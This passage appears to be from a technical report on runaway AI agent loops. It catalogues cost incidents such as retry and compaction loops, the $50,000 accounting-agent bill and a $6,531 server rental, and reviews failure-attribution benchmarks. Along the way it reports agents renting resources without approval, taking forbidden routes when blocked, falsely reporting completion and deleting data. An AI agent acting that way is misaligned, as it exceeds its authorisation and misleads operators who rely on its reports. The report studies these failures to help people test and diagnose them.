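The run passes if the agent names the obstacle and stops without using the forbidden route. The tester should record repetition, escalation and false completion separately, because a change that reduces one can increase another. Detecting rare behaviour also requires many runs. If an agent never uses the forbidden route in 50 runs, it could still use that route in as many as about 6% of runs over the long term.

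The wording of the goal is worth varying too. After the July incident, the Codex user added a rule to every task telling the agent to make no paid external calls and, on reaching a limit, to record the current state and stop. Running the test with and without such a rule shows whether the agent follows it when blocked or just had no need to break it.

A harness can also handle different blocks differently. Claude Code clears the goal when the account runs out of credit, but keeps it active after a rate limit, which it treats as temporary. Users may see the same limit-reached message in both cases, so a tester should trigger both.

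## What the documented runaway-cost cases show

Few companies publish what a runaway agent cost them, so the public evidence is mostly bug reports, forum posts and news articles. Khan's catalogue of bug reports, published in June 2026, contains 63 confirmed incidents of overspending from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026.

### How Khan chose and coded the cases

Khan selected agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars and either a budget or cost setting or an issue about runaway spending. Khan then searched their issues for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit", found 167 candidates, and kept the 110 that stated a loss or a jump in token use, described a specific mechanism, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed incidents. The rest are 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for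 budget features and 5 borderline cases.

Because Khan looked for overruns, the catalogue can't show how often agents overspend, but it does show that the problem recurs in independently built projects. Khan also found no case in which somebody prevented an overrun before any user had paid, but a prevented overrun rarely leads to a bug report. Entries rose from 18 for 2023 to 52 for 2025, but the use of agents also grew, and Khan doesn't treat the rise as a sign that the problem is getting worse.

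To test whether the selection had created the pattern, Khan also read 186 issues from 20 popular projects chosen without searching for cost problems. Twelve of the 20 projects had at least one qualifying case. This suggests that many projects have the problem, but only one person coded these issues, and more than half of the cases are based on an issue's title and first comment. The sample also doesn't show how often the problem occurs per run or per user.

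For the main catalogue, a second rater labelled the issues again without seeing the original labels. The four labels were a bug that the project had fixed, an unfixed bug, behaviour that the maintainers considered intended, and a feature request. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

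The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4%. Chance would have produced agreement of about 35%, so κ = (0.894 − 0.35) ÷ 0.65 = 0.837, which is high. But κ measures agreement on the four labels and applies only indirectly to the count of 63. The two bug labels together cover 82 issues, and Khan acknowledges that no single column in the published data identifies the confirmed incidents.

The raters agreed much less on what had gone wrong. Khan sorted all 110 entries into eight mechanisms, and the second rater chose the same one for only 58 of them, for a kappa of 0.44. The table also lists a kappa for each mechanism against all the others. These values come from Khan's *token budgets catalog* (2026), the data set behind the paper.

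| Mechanism | Entries | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop: the agent or harness keeps repeating an action | 27 | 0.33 |
| Cost reporting: the displayed cost is wrong or missing | 22 | 0.78 |
| Context growth: the model receives far more text than it needs | 13 | 0.37 |
| Storage: saved conversations or state add to the cost | 13 | 0.53 |
| No budget feature: the framework has no overall spending limit | 12 | 0.18 |
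| Delegation: agents start or call other agents | 11 | 0.25 |
| Dropped settings: the framework doesn't pass a setting on to the provider | 6 | 0.31 |
| Media: images and similar content inflate the token count | 6 | 0.65 |

The retry group is the largest, but its boundaries are unclear. The raters disagreed about whether 25 of the 110 entries were retry loops, almost as many as the 27 that Khan put in the group. Some of the entries show why. One is a complaint that LangGraph does *not* retry after a validation error. In another, an application hangs after exceeding a rate limit. A third concerns a single message of 1.66 million tokens, far over the limit of 200,000, that cost $4.99. So the catalogue doesn't show that there were 27 retry loops or that retries cause a quarter of all overruns.

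Most entries don't state a loss in money. The losses that users did report range from a few dollars to about $2,150. The largest was 2,000 euros, which a user of Danswer, a workplace search tool, spent in a few days. Khan attributes this loss to the lack of a budget feature and doesn't classify it as a retry loop.

### Loops in the catalogue, step by step

Even a simple retry can leave it unclear how much money was lost. In November 2024, a user of the coding agent Aider reported spending $83 in a day because of retries after rate limits, which are a provider's temporary refusals to accept more requests. Another user reported that Aider sent one message with 114,000 tokens, hit the rate limit and tried again, and that the final count was 915,000 tokens, at a cost of $2.75.

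The final count is almost exactly eight times the original, so Aider had apparently counted eight attempts. The cost is almost exactly $3 per million tokens, which suggests that Aider calculated it from the token count instead of taking it from a bill. If the provider charged for every attempt, the retries multiplied the cost by eight, but if it charged only for the one it accepted, the message cost about 34 cents and the retries added nothing. Only the provider's bill would show which happened. Aider's maintainer regarded the issue as a display problem, and a bot closed it a month later without a fix.

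A loop in the JavaScript version of Deep Agents, reported in December 2025, seems to have involved no mistake by the model at all. The entry blames an interaction between a token limit on tool results, a feature that moves large results into files, and a line limit on the tool that reads files. The sequence was probably this:

1. A tool returns a result that exceeds the token limit.
2. The harness saves the result to a file and tells the model where it is.
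3. The model opens the file, and the reading tool returns the permitted number of lines.
4. Those lines are long enough to exceed the token limit again, so the harness saves them to a file, and the cycle returns to step 2.

Each part is reasonable on its own, but one limit counts tokens and the other counts lines. LangChain has since fixed the problem. A tester can look for similar problems by giving an agent a file that consists of a few extremely long lines.

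Claude Code had a loop in its compaction, which summarises older history to free enough context for many more steps. If the context is still nearly full afterwards, the harness soon has to compact again, and each compaction requires another model call on a long text. One user spent $235 in four days this way in October 2025. That issue ended with a fix, but a bot closed a similar one from August for inactivity, and Khan found references to at least ten more from the same months.

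Compaction can also loop for other reasons. *Claude Code Auto-Compact Death Spiral* (yurukusa, 2026) describes overnight sessions in which errors in the file history made each compaction fail, and each failure immediately triggered the next. yurukusa offers a tool that interrupts such loops, and so has some stake in the problem, but the mechanism fits the earlier reports. In all of them, the harness triggers the repetition, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily stop the loop. A limit on the agent's steps helps only if it also counts compactions.

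In a LangGraph case from January 2026, an agent that turns questions into database queries kept running almost the same query until the framework's step limit stopped it. According to Future AGI, a vendor that retells the case, the database tool kept returning results, but the agent never treated any of them as final. A limit on failed attempts would have had no effect because every query succeeded.

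### The accounting agent and the $50,000 bill

Mandiant, a security firm that investigates incidents for its clients, described the best-known costly loop of 2026 in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). The details here come from Churchill's retelling in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026).

A global financial-services company had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its accounts and could read and write to its internal billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a null marks an empty entry), and the formatting tool it called to deal with the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent then tried repeatedly to correct the entry. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

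The bill works out to about $3.30 per call. If a single failed attempt did no harm beyond its price, the amplification factor was around 15,000. That figure leaves out the disrupted transactions, which may have been more serious than the bill. Churchill doesn't give their cost.

This probably wasn't a simple loop. 15,000 calls in an hour is one every 0.24 seconds, and an agent that waits for a model's answer before the next call could hardly keep up that pace, especially with calls large enough to cost $3.30. Either many calls ran in parallel, perhaps because each attempt started several others, or a large share went to paid services other than a language model. Churchill calls the loop "recursive", which fits the first explanation but doesn't establish it. The difference matters for prevention because a limit of 20 steps per run would have stopped a single loop but not thousands of short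 runs.

A test that made the formatting tool fail every time would probably have exposed the loop before deployment, and testers could have written it without knowing about null values. Churchill argues that adversarial testing couldn't have found the fault because there was no adversary, which is true of tests that only simulate attackers.

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same Mandiant report, so it doesn't independently confirm the case. Mandiant is a better source than an anonymous post because it has experience with investigations and put its name to the account. Outsiders still can't check the case because the company involved is unnamed.

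The number of calls alone is a poor guide to the cost of a loop. In the forum post *Infinite Loop Bug Caused Unintended Charges*, a user of Cursor, a commercial code editor, reports that its AI repeated the same message over 600 times across four attempts, for about $3, or half a cent per message. An OpenClaw session in Khan's data made 123 model calls in 16 minutes for $4.85, or about 4 cents each. The calls in the Mandiant case cost more than 600 times as much as the Cursor messages. To cap spending by limiting calls, an operator therefore has to know the most a single call can cost.

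### The $47,000 story

Articles about runaway agents often repeat a story about a $47,000 bill. In Kelly's version, published by the vendor Waxell, four LangChain agents doing market research in November 2025 entered an infinite loop that ran for 11 days, and nobody noticed until it was over. Septim Labs' *The Tokenocalypse* attributes the same sum to Claude Code sub-agents that can start further sub-agents.

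These two accounts can't both be accurate if they describe the same incident. A limit on rounds would stop four agents that keep exchanging messages, but it might never apply to a growing number of sub-agents that each run only briefly.

A $47,000 bill is possible. Over 11 days, it comes to about $178 an hour. If the agents together made one call every ten seconds, each call would have cost about 49 cents, which is plausible for a long context. But this shows only that such a loop could cost that much, and an invented story could pass the same test.

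There is no known first-hand account from the team that paid the $47,000 bill, and there are no known invoices or logs. The general point that unattended agents can keep spending for days is still reliable, but the Claude Code user's $235 is better evidence for it. The $47,000 figure shouldn't be used in a risk estimate, and several articles repeating it don't count as several sources.

The same caution applies to a claim that Claude Code used 1.67 billion tokens in five hours in July 2025. No original report of it is known, and neither of the two Claude Code issues in Khan's catalogue is that case. The rate would be about 93,000 tokens per second, or one call with a full 200,000-token context roughly every two seconds, which is more likely with several agents in parallel than with one.

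### Large bills with other causes

In some cases, a fault outside the agent makes it look as if the agent can't stop repeating a mistake. On 29 July 2026, a Codex user on Windows used up an entire usage allowance without getting any results. The user's post, *GPT-5.6*, reports 25,000 calls and 76 re-initialisations in one session. The app became very slow, and its window repeatedly went blank or restarted.

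The user concluded from the local logs that the Codex app had got stuck in a cycle of restarts and compactions. Larger jobs, with more calls, had finished normally earlier that month, which is a good argument for this conclusion. But it is one user's reading of the logs, and something in the session may still have set off the restarts. If the user is right, changing the model or its instructions wouldn't have helped.

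A second user describes a related failure in *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*. The user asked for a small change, and Codex repeatedly announced what it was going to do and then compacted its context. It sometimes returned to issues it had already completed, which could happen if the summary left out the finished work. The loop used up the user's whole weekly allowance. In both cases the user had a subscription allowance that capped the financial loss, whereas the accounting agent had no such cap.

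The bill for scanning DN42, a hobby computer network, shows that an agent can run up large costs without a loop. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent rented five large Amazon servers in May 2026 for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours. Amazon later reduced it to $1,894, and the operator asked the community for donations. The original bill comes to about $54 per server per hour, many times the usual price of such a machine, so other charges probably made up most of it. The agent needed a spending limit or a person's approval before renting anything, because a limit on retries wouldn't have prevented the cost.

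In *I accidentally burned ~$6,000 of Claude usage overnight with one command*, another user, procrastinator_eng, describes a loop that worked exactly as instructed. The command told Claude to check open code changes every 30 minutes. The user forgot about it, and it ran 46 times in 26 hours. A long analytics session was also open, and the two together used roughly $6,000. If the checks had caused all of it, each would have cost about $130, which seems high for a routine check, so the title may overstate the command's share. The user reports no model error, so the amplification factor is undefined, as it was for the correct refund that a harness sent three times. The usage dashboard was several days behind, so checking it would not have revealed the problem in time.

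A sudden bill can also come from theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attackers who use stolen credentials to run models on other people's accounts. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases. An investigator should therefore compare the bill with the agent's own log before looking for a loop. Requests that appear only on the bill may indicate theft but don't prove it, because the Codex session that spent $453 through a paid service also left no trace in the agent's request log.

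### Grading the evidence

The cost and cause of an incident are best graded separately, because a case can have good evidence for one and almost none for the other. A provider's bill is strong evidence of cost, while a figure calculated by the agent's software is weaker. The strongest evidence of cause is a fix that removes the problem or a trace that others can inspect. One user's reading of the logs is weaker, and a retelling by someone who wasn't there adds no evidence beyond its source.

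By this standard, the cases with the largest sums tend to have the weakest evidence. The compaction loop, which cost one user $235, is supported by a fix and many similar reports. The $47,000 story has no known origin, and the $78,000 case with 826 child tasks depends on an unnamed user's account. Large losses aren't necessarily rare, since companies have good reasons to keep them private and Khan's catalogue leaves out closed-source products such as Cursor.

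Financial loss may not be the most common harm either. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, collects 137 incidents in which agents caused real-world damage. Its chart classifies 10 as financial harm and its text 19, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. On either count, deleted data and code were several times as common (69 or 65 incidents), and a spending alert would miss most of those.

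In the table, "missing bound" means a limit that would have stopped or reduced the spending in the reported version of events.

| Case | Trigger | What repeated | Missing bound | Reported cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider, November 2024 | Rate limit | The same request | Total tokens per message, including retries | $83 in one day | Moderate for the retries, weak for the cost |
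| Claude Code, October 2025 | Context still nearly full after compaction | Compaction | Consecutive compactions | $235 in four days | Strong for the cause, moderate for the cost |
| Deep Agents, December 2025 | Oversized tool result | Saving and rereading it | Repeated reads of the same content | Not stated | Strong for the cause |
| Accounting agent, reported September 2026 | Null value and a failed tool | Attempts to correct the entry | Total calls and spending | About $50,000 | Moderate; a named investigator but an anonymous company |
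| The $47,000 story, 2025 | Unknown | Messages between agents, or sub-agents starting others | Depends on the version | $47,000 | Very weak |
| Codex on Windows, July 2026 | Unknown; the app is the suspect | Restarts and compactions | Restarts per session | One usage allowance | Moderate for the waste, weak for the cause |
| DN42 scan, May 2026 | Choice of oversized servers | Nothing | Spending, or approval before renting | $6,531, later $1,894 | Moderate for the bill, weak for its breakdown |
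| Forgotten Claude command | A schedule that the user left running | A check every 30 minutes | An end time | About $6,000, including another session | Moderate for the schedule, weak for its share of the cost |

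## Finding the responsible step when steps repeat

Most accounts of harmful loops name a trigger that somebody picked by reading the log. Researchers call the systematic version of this work "failure attribution", in which they examine the trajectory of a failed run to identify the step that made it fail. This is difficult even in ordinary runs, and harder in a loop, where the same mistake may occur dozens of times but the usual definition of a cause allows only one step.

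Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set out the definition that most later work uses. Take a failed run, leave everything before step *t* unchanged, and replace the action at step *t* with a correct one. If the run then succeeds, step *t* is a decisive error. If several steps qualify, the earliest one is the decisive step:

t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns the failure into a success

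Which step counts as decisive depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", so the agent makes no further mistakes. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, instead define the decisive step by letting the real system continue from the corrected action. The two definitions usually identify the same step when a run contains a single mistake, but they can identify different steps in a loop.

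### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the benchmark researchers use to test most attribution methods. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, on questions that require web browsing, reading files or writing code. An algorithm assembled the agents for 126 of the runs, each of which has at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, the system with the task ledger. They average 52 steps, and the longest has 130.

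The agents in both groups ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Accuracy on Who&When therefore measures how well a method diagnoses that model's mistakes, and current agents may fail in less obvious ways.

Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They spent about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion, so the published labels look more certain than they are.

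### How DeFA traces a failure

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, use a language model to work through a log in four stages:

1. **Connect the steps.** Each step becomes a node in a graph. Edges link a tool request to its result, an instruction to the agent's response, and any piece of information to the later steps that use it. If the log is long, the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.
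2. **List the suspects.** The model compares every step with the task's requirements and lists those that may have contributed to the failure.
3. **Trace each suspect.** The model works backwards to find where a suspect step got its information, and forwards to find which steps passed on, amplified or corrected the error. This produces a second graph of how the failure spread.
4. **Substitute a correction.** For each plausible cause, the model considers whether a correct action was possible at that point, and whether the run would have succeeded if it had continued from there.

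In one example, the agents have to count the films that appear in two rankings. At step 12, a browsing agent retrieves a table. At step 16, another agent compares the rankings but leaves out *Demon Slayer*, which is tenth in one of them, and includes the film just below it instead. The answer given at step 19 is five, but the correct answer is six.

The graph links steps 12, 16 and 19. The table from step 12 contains the missing film, so the retrieval did not cause the error. Step 19 only passes on the wrong count. Correcting the comparison at step 16 changes the answer to six. DeFA therefore selects step 16, as the experts did.

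In stage 4, the model predicts what would have happened without rerunning anything. This is easy when the remaining work is counting films. For a loop, the model would have to predict whether the agent repeats the mistake after the correction.

The links between steps seem to help. When Deng and colleagues removed them from the final stage but kept the same suspects, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

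*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach and labels the relation between pairs of suspect steps. Its "redundancy" label applies to a step that repeats earlier information without adding evidence or changing the course of the run. FALAT normally drops such steps from the search, which makes it less likely to attribute the first mistake to the twentieth retry. However, this also leaves the retries out of the diagnosis, even if they caused most of the harm.

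### Current accuracy

The best method in Zhang and colleagues' original tests found the decisive step in 14.2% of cases. In June 2026, Rafi and colleagues found it in 46.0% of the short runs and 29.1% of the long ones, using a different model for each group.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted current models to find the responsible step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026), Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues introduced SOAP, which computes a suspicion score for each step from the internal activations of a small open model.

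| Method | Model that reads the log | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| Direct prompt | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Direct prompt | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Direct prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

A plain prompt to a current model does about as well as FALAT did with older models, or better. FALAT might also improve the newer models' results, but the published comparison doesn't include those models. Small differences in the table mean little because Zheng and colleagues' percentages correspond to 63 short and 28 long runs, so one long run changes the long-run score by 3.6 points.

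Deng and colleagues pool all 184 runs, so their 52.7% doesn't fit in either column. DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 or more steps. Loops are also most likely to occur in long runs.

Finding the approximate step is easier. With MiniMax 2.5, FALAT came within five steps of the labeled step in 53.4% of the long runs. This is useful if the mistake happened once, but in a loop that repeats every three steps, an answer three steps off may point to a different occurrence of the same mistake.

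Some of the reported accuracy may also reflect where in a run the labelled step usually falls. In the short Who&When runs, the decisive step is on average about the fourth of nine. When Zheng and colleagues gave models the whole log at once, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters found the step in 23.8% of these runs, compared with 11.1% for a version with 7 billion, though the smaller model probably wasn't better at diagnosis. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting how much a method improves on guessing from position alone.

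In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), models trained on a benchmark's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points on runs from one agent system, ALFAgent, by relying on where the agent's reasoning stopped. Adding more task-related reasoning after that point lowered their accuracy by up to 99 points. A loop also adds text after the original error, so a high benchmark score may not carry over to looping runs.

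DeFA scored much higher, 80.3%, on text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *CatchBench* (2026), that benchmark contains 12,326 runs in which researchers planted controlled errors. Its labels are more reliable because the researchers knew what they had changed, but a planted error is easier to find than a failure that developed through repetition.

### One mistake at four steps

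Suppose the refund agent has to refund $40 exactly once. The shop's ledger updates only overnight. Whenever the agent stops, the harness checks the ledger for a refund. If there is none, the harness restarts the agent, up to three times.

| Steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The agent reads the request and finds the order |
| 3 | It sends $40, and the payment service accepts the refund |
| 4 | It finds no refund in the ledger and wrongly concludes that the refund failed |
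| 5 | It sends another $40 |
| 6 | It reports that it has finished, but the check finds no refund in the ledger and the harness restarts it |
| 7–9 | The same as steps 4–6 |
| 10–12 | The same as steps 4–6 |
| 13–15 | The same again, but no restarts remain and the run ends |

The customer receives five refunds, or $200. The agent made the same mistake at steps 4, 7, 10 and 13.

Step 4 is decisive under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because the customer receives $40 if the agent correctly concludes at that step that the refund is pending and does everything correctly afterwards.

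Jin and colleagues require the real system to continue after the correction. When it does, the agent recognises that the refund is pending and stops. The ledger is still empty, so the harness restarts the agent, which misreads the ledger again. Correcting step 7, 10 or 13 can't prevent the failure either, because the extra refund at step 5 has already gone out. If the agent always misreads an empty ledger, the run has no decisive step.

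Rafi and colleagues allow for this in their general definition, which selects the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough. Here the set is steps 4, 7, 10 and 13. But this definition, like any method that selects only agent steps, cannot identify a fix to the completion check, which causes much of the problem by reading an out-of-date ledger. If the check had queried the payment service directly, the run would have ended after step 6 with one extra refund.

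FALAT's tests look for a single step, and its final check compares the chosen step only with the two steps on either side. The mistakes here are three steps apart, so if FALAT chose step 7, this check wouldn't compare it with step 4.

Real logs have a similar problem. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the agents had planned and tried several times, and each try could contain its own decisive error. In one run with four tries, the agents first scrolled through a website to find a page and then switched to its calendar, and the two approaches failed at different points. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels that Ma and colleagues considered certain, but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

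Human experts also disagree about which step is responsible. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently label every step in 289 logs, and the experts differed over the responsible step in up to about 60% of cases. Kim and colleagues argue that models do badly on earlier benchmarks largely because those benchmarks accept only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but models can also be wrong. GPT-5 missed almost half even on the labels that Ma and colleagues trusted.

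### Errors that a retry would usually fix

Agents don't behave identically every time, so a correction may rescue one re-run and not the next. Suppose the refund agent misreads an empty ledger with probability *q* each time it looks. After a correction at step 4, the three restarts give it three more chances to make the mistake. If the chances are independent, the run succeeds with probability

(1 − q)³

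This is 73% if q is 0.1, 12.5% if q is 0.5, and 0.1% if q is 0.9. So whether step 4 counts as decisive depends on how often the agent makes the mistake, which a single re-run can't show.

The definition can also give too much weight to errors that agents usually correct themselves. For example, an agent might enter a date in the wrong format but fix it on the next attempt in 95% of runs. In one of the remaining runs, it never fixes the date, and the task fails. Correcting the date would have rescued that run, so the definition treats the wrong format as the decisive error. But the developer can learn more by asking why the agent didn't correct itself as it usually does.

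In this case, a successful re-run with the date corrected would be weak evidence that the wrong date caused the failure, since 95% of re-runs would succeed even with the wrong date. It is more useful to compare the failure rates with and without the correction, which differ by 5 percentage points if the corrected runs never fail.

Ma and colleagues test their explanations of failures by running the system again. Their method, DoVer, edits an instruction or plan at the suspected step, keeps everything before it, and lets the agents continue. With Magentic-One, this turned 18% to 28% of failed tries into successes. It confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the explanations and left the rest undecided. Editing instructions also can't give an agent an ability it lacks, such as searching within a web page.

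### The distance between the error and the damage

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step, which nobody notices until the agent falls into an infinite loop. The first step caused the loop, but it may have looked reasonable at the time.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call a related effect "downstream contamination". After an early mistake, later steps contain error messages, contradictions and failed recovery attempts, so a method that scores each step separately tends to select one of those later steps as the responsible one. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 opens an irrelevant page, and the agents spend later steps trying to recover. In the long runs, an average of about 35 steps follow the decisive step.

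SOAP tries to correct for this by passing part of each late step's suspicion score back to the earlier steps it depends on. It estimates this dependence from the model's attention, which measures how much the model draws on each part of the text. With Qwen3.5-9B, the correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the long ones, where the error and its consequences were furthest apart.

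An investigator should look for the damaging step as well as the original error. In the earlier example of the yearly total, the agent made the error when it left out March because the file was missing, and the damage would occur when somebody adopted a budget based on that total. Handling missing files better would prevent that mistake, and a check before the budget takes effect could also catch others in the total.

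### What the log leaves out

Before step 7 in the refund trace, the harness sends the agent a message that the ledger contains no refund, with an instruction to continue. If the log records only the agent's outputs, this message is missing, and the agent seems to finish the task and then start looking for a failed refund for no reason. A reviewer would probably blame the model for behaviour that the harness prompted.

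A summary can mislead the reviewer in the same direction. Suppose that after step 9 the harness summarizes the history and leaves out that the payment service accepted the refund at step 3. At step 10, the model's context contains an empty ledger and no sign of a successful payment, so it is fairly reasonable for the model to conclude that the refund failed. The reviewer, who has the full log, sees the acceptance at step 3 and assumes the model ignored it.

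The TraceElephant benchmark provides the context that the agent received at each step, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues removed that context so that the runs would match the Who&When format. This makes their results easier to compare, but the results don't measure how much the context would have helped. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* notes that many datasets contain only partial traces and that access to the full trajectory can change which step a method selects.

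The tools that diagnose failures also shorten logs. SOAP drops the oldest steps when its input exceeds 8,192 tokens. In a long loop, the original error may be gone by the time SOAP scores the last retry, in which case it can't link the two directly. DeFA keeps summaries of distant segments, which may preserve the link if the summary includes the error.

To avoid these problems, the harness should save the exact input to every model call, including any summaries and the messages the harness itself adds. It should also log automatic retries separately.

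### Counting steps or runs

Repetition also distorts error rates. Suppose an agent completes ten runs. Nine are clean and have 20 steps each. In the tenth, the agent gets stuck and repeats the same bad step 200 times. The error rate per step is

200 ÷ (200 + 9 × 20) = 200 ÷ 380 = 53%

but only one run in ten went wrong, so the error rate per run is 10%. Both calculations are correct, but "the agent is wrong 53% of the time" would be a misleading description of an agent that got stuck once.

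The per-step rate also depends on the harness. If a limit had stopped the bad run after 20 steps, the rate would have been 20 ÷ 200, or 10%. The model would have started just as many loops, but it would look five times as reliable by this measure.

Counting steps also makes the result look more precise than it is. The 200 bad steps all come from one failure, so they aren't independent. Treating all 380 steps as independent would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. With one failure in ten runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

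The rate per run also has a weakness, because a run with one bad step counts the same as a run with 200. A better report would give the number of runs that contained a loop, the length of each loop and the harm it did. Here, that would be one loop of 200 steps in ten runs.

### How benchmarks label repeated steps

Who&When labels only one step per run, so it can't record a repeated mistake. Other datasets label more than one. *CatchBench* lists TRAIL, which has 841 labelled errors in 148 runs, and AgentProcessBench, which labels 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. AgentProcessBench reports both step-label accuracy and the first incorrect step, which at least separates where the errors began from how long they continued.

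Only one known dataset has an explicit rule for repetition. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) labelled every step that contributed to the failure in 88 runs by Qwen3.5-27B. If an agent repeated an equivalent search after the same unsuccessful result, they marked every repeat but not the first attempt, which they regarded as legitimate exploration.

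If an agent runs the same fruitless search at steps 4, 7, 10 and 13, Yeh and colleagues would label steps 7, 10 and 13. Under Who&When's definition, the responsible step would normally be step 4, if a better search there would have solved the task. Both choices are defensible, but a method that matches one set of labels exactly would match none of the other.

Yeh and colleagues reject the requirement that correcting a single step rescue the run, because several errors often combine to cause a failure and annotators can't easily test what would have happened. Their rule handles loops better, but the data are limited. The runs average about seven steps and never exceed 20. The team also removed runs that failed only because a search service always timed out, since the cause was obvious. Some of those runs might have been useful examples of futile retries.

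As far as is known, none of these papers reports accuracy separately for runs with loops. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' evidence on failed retries and Ma and colleagues' results on repeated tries suggest that accuracy would be lower on such runs, but nobody has measured by how much. An operator who wants to rely on one of these tools should first test it on looping runs with known causes.

### Grouping repeated steps into one episode

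When a run loops, treating the repeated steps as one episode is more useful than searching for a single decisive step. An episode starts when the agent first makes a mistake and ends when it stops making that mistake or the run ends. It includes the steps in between, such as restart messages and failed checks. Repeats of the mistake with slightly different wording belong to the same episode. If the agent makes a different mistake, as when the refund agent switches to a manual bank transfer, the reviewer should record that escalation as a separate episode and note what led to it.

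Ma and colleagues similarly split a log wherever the agents make a new plan, then look for an error in each part. This works well when each plan fails for a different reason. If every new plan repeats the same false premise, the parts belong in one episode.

For each episode, the reviewer should then name the first error, the reason it continued, and the first irreversible act. These can have different causes and may need different fixes. The table applies the rule to the trace above and to three earlier cases.

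| Case | First error | Why it continued | First irreversible act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five refunds of $40 | The agent takes an empty ledger to mean that the refund failed (step 4) | The completion check reads the same ledger, and the harness restarts the agent | The second refund (step 5) |
| A $400 refund sent three times | The model enters $400 instead of $40 | The harness retries after each timeout | The first payment |
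| Deep Agents file loop | Two limits in the harness conflict | Each attempt to read the file produces another oversized result | None known, apart from the cost of the calls |
| Accounting agent with the $50,000 bill | The formatting tool fails on a record with a null value | No effective limit stops the attempts | Unknown |

In the first case, the mistake at step 4 led to one extra $40 refund before the first restart, and the three restarts led to three more, for a total loss of $160. A complete report would name both the mistake and the faulty completion check, which contributed to $120 of that loss.

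The table also shows where an investigation is incomplete. The public account of the accounting agent mentions disrupted transactions but doesn't identify the first harmful change to the company's records, so an investigator with access to the logs should look for it.

Reviewers may still disagree about where an episode begins or why it continued, and no known study has tested whether they agree more often on episodes than on single steps. A sensible test would use In and colleagues' approach, in which several people label the same runs independently and the results keep their disagreements.

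## Measuring the loop's share with paired runs

A log records what happened in a failed run, but not what would have happened if the harness had stopped after the first attempt. To find that out, a tester has to run the agent with and without the loop. Paired runs start the same task from the same state and differ in only one chosen factor. The factors here are the error and the loop, so a full test needs four kinds of run to cover each being present or absent.

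### The test procedure

1. Save the complete state just before the step to be tested. This includes the agent's context and files, the records in every service it uses, and any requests still in progress.
2. Insert one realistic error, ideally one that the agent has made before. Change the request after the model has written it and before the tool executes it.
3. Run the agent from the saved state with the loop active, then again with the loop's repetition off. Decide beforehand what "off" means, for example that the run ends after the first timeout and a person takes over.
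4. Do both runs again without the error.
5. Repeat all four many times.
6. Compare the money lost, the number of external actions, and the severity of the worst action. Keep these separate, because an escalation from a refund to a deleted account may cost nothing and involve only one extra action. Also record whether the agent completed the task, since switching off a loop can do harm too.

Gurram (2026) followed part of this procedure in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In one run of each pair, the test program changed one value in the agent's first tool call, for instance replacing London with Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs from seven older models, the share of wrong final results rose from 52.4% in the unaltered runs to 74.5% in the altered runs. The rise was 44.7 percentage points in the pairs where the altered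 run made at least one tool call and none of its calls failed validation.

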